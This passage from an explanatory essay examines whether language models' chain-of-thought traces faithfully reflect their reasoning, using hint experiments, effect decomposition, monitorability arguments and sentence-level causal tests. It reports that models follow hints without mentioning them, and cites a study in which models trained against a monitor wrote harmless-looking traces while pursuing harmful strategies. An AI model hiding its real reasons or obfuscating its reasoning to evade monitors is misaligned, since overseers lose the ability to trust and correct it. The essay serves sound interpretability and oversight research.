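If the chance per trace is 0.2 percent, the result is only about 3 percent, so different base rates could also explain the difference between the hints. Someone who reads a single trace still has an 87 percent chance of not seeing the hint.

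The third kind of evidence is stronger. Zaman and Srivastava separated the effect of the hint into a direct part and a part that passes through the trace:

direct effect = P(hinted answer, given the hint and the ordinary trace) − P(hinted answer, given no hint and the ordinary trace)

indirect effect = P(hinted answer, given no hint and the hinted trace) − P(hinted answer, given no hint and the ordinary trace)

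Suppose the three probabilities are 0.35 with the hint and the ordinary trace, 0.50 with the hinted trace alone, and 0.10 with neither. The direct effect is then 0.25 and the indirect effect is 0.40. In the actual experiment with the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three smaller models on all three datasets. The traces therefore passed on part of the hint's influence without mentioning the hint.

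But a misleading trace could pass this test too. If a model writes a one-sided argument for B because of the hint and ends with "so the answer is B", copying that text into a prompt without the hint would make B more likely. Barez and colleagues similarly distinguish a causal trace, whose steps affect the answer, from a faithful one, which also includes all the important factors.

Whether an omission matters depends on what the reader wants to know. Zaman and Srivastava are right that leaving out the hint doesn't make the other sentences irrelevant. But if a hint changed the model's answer from A to B, a reader who asks why it chose B over A needs to know about the hint. A trace that omits it gives that reader a wrong explanation, because it would lead them to expect B even without the hint.

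#### When the task requires the text

*When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) argues that traces are more informative when the model can't do the task without them, because a model can do only a limited number of successive operations before it produces a token. If a task needs more, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. The text is then part of the computation, so a monitor is more likely to find what it needs there.

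*Legibility is Not Interpretability* provides some support. Almost all responses to AIME problems contained at least one consequential step, while the proportion was lower on easier datasets. But responses to the easiest problems were also shorter, so they had fewer chances to contain one.

The argument is most convincing for intermediate results, such as the 419,430 in the base-16 trace, and less convincing for motives and biases. A model may have to write out a long calculation without having to write why it chose its method, and it can follow a hint or favor a candidate without many steps. The filler-token results show that a model could need the tokens without needing their content. Training can also change what appears in the text. Barez and colleagues cite a study by Baker and colleagues in which rewarding models for traces that passed a monitor led them to write harmless-looking traces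 while still carrying out harmful strategies.

The argument therefore gives more reason to trust a trace on a hard mathematics problem than one on a résumé. In both cases, it is still necessary to test which parts of the trace the model used.

### Three claims about a sentence

Resampling can support the claim that a sentence changed the answer, as it does for sentence 13 of the base-16 trace. The claim applies to the model's possible continuations from that point, given that question, and not to one particular trace. Resampling also doesn't establish that the sentence's meaning made the difference.

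**The claim that an earlier sentence was used in producing a later one** is stronger because it concerns how the influence traveled. Blocking attention to the earlier sentence can support this claim if it changes the predictions for the later one more than blocking attention to comparable sentences does. A sentence can pass this test without changing the answer, as sentence 46, which introduces the recheck of the calculation, probably would. The later sentence may also use the earlier one only by copying a phrase.

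If a sentence's content explains what the model writes later, changing that content should change the later text in the way the new content implies. Suppose a researcher changes 419,430 to 619,430 in sentence 32 and wherever the trace repeats it. The new number needs 20 bits, so a model that relies on it should now conclude 20 instead of 19. A paraphrase that keeps the original number should still lead to 19. Both results together would be good evidence that the number itself mattered. A failure to conclude 20 would be inconclusive, because the model might have noticed that 619,430 doesn't match its earlier working and corrected it.

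The researcher would also have to rule out a cause that the trace doesn't mention. If the question contained a hint that the answer was 19, the model might write 19 whatever number came before it. Even accurate attribution scores from the original prompt can't rule this out. The researcher has to change the question as well, and can only test for influences that someone has thought of.
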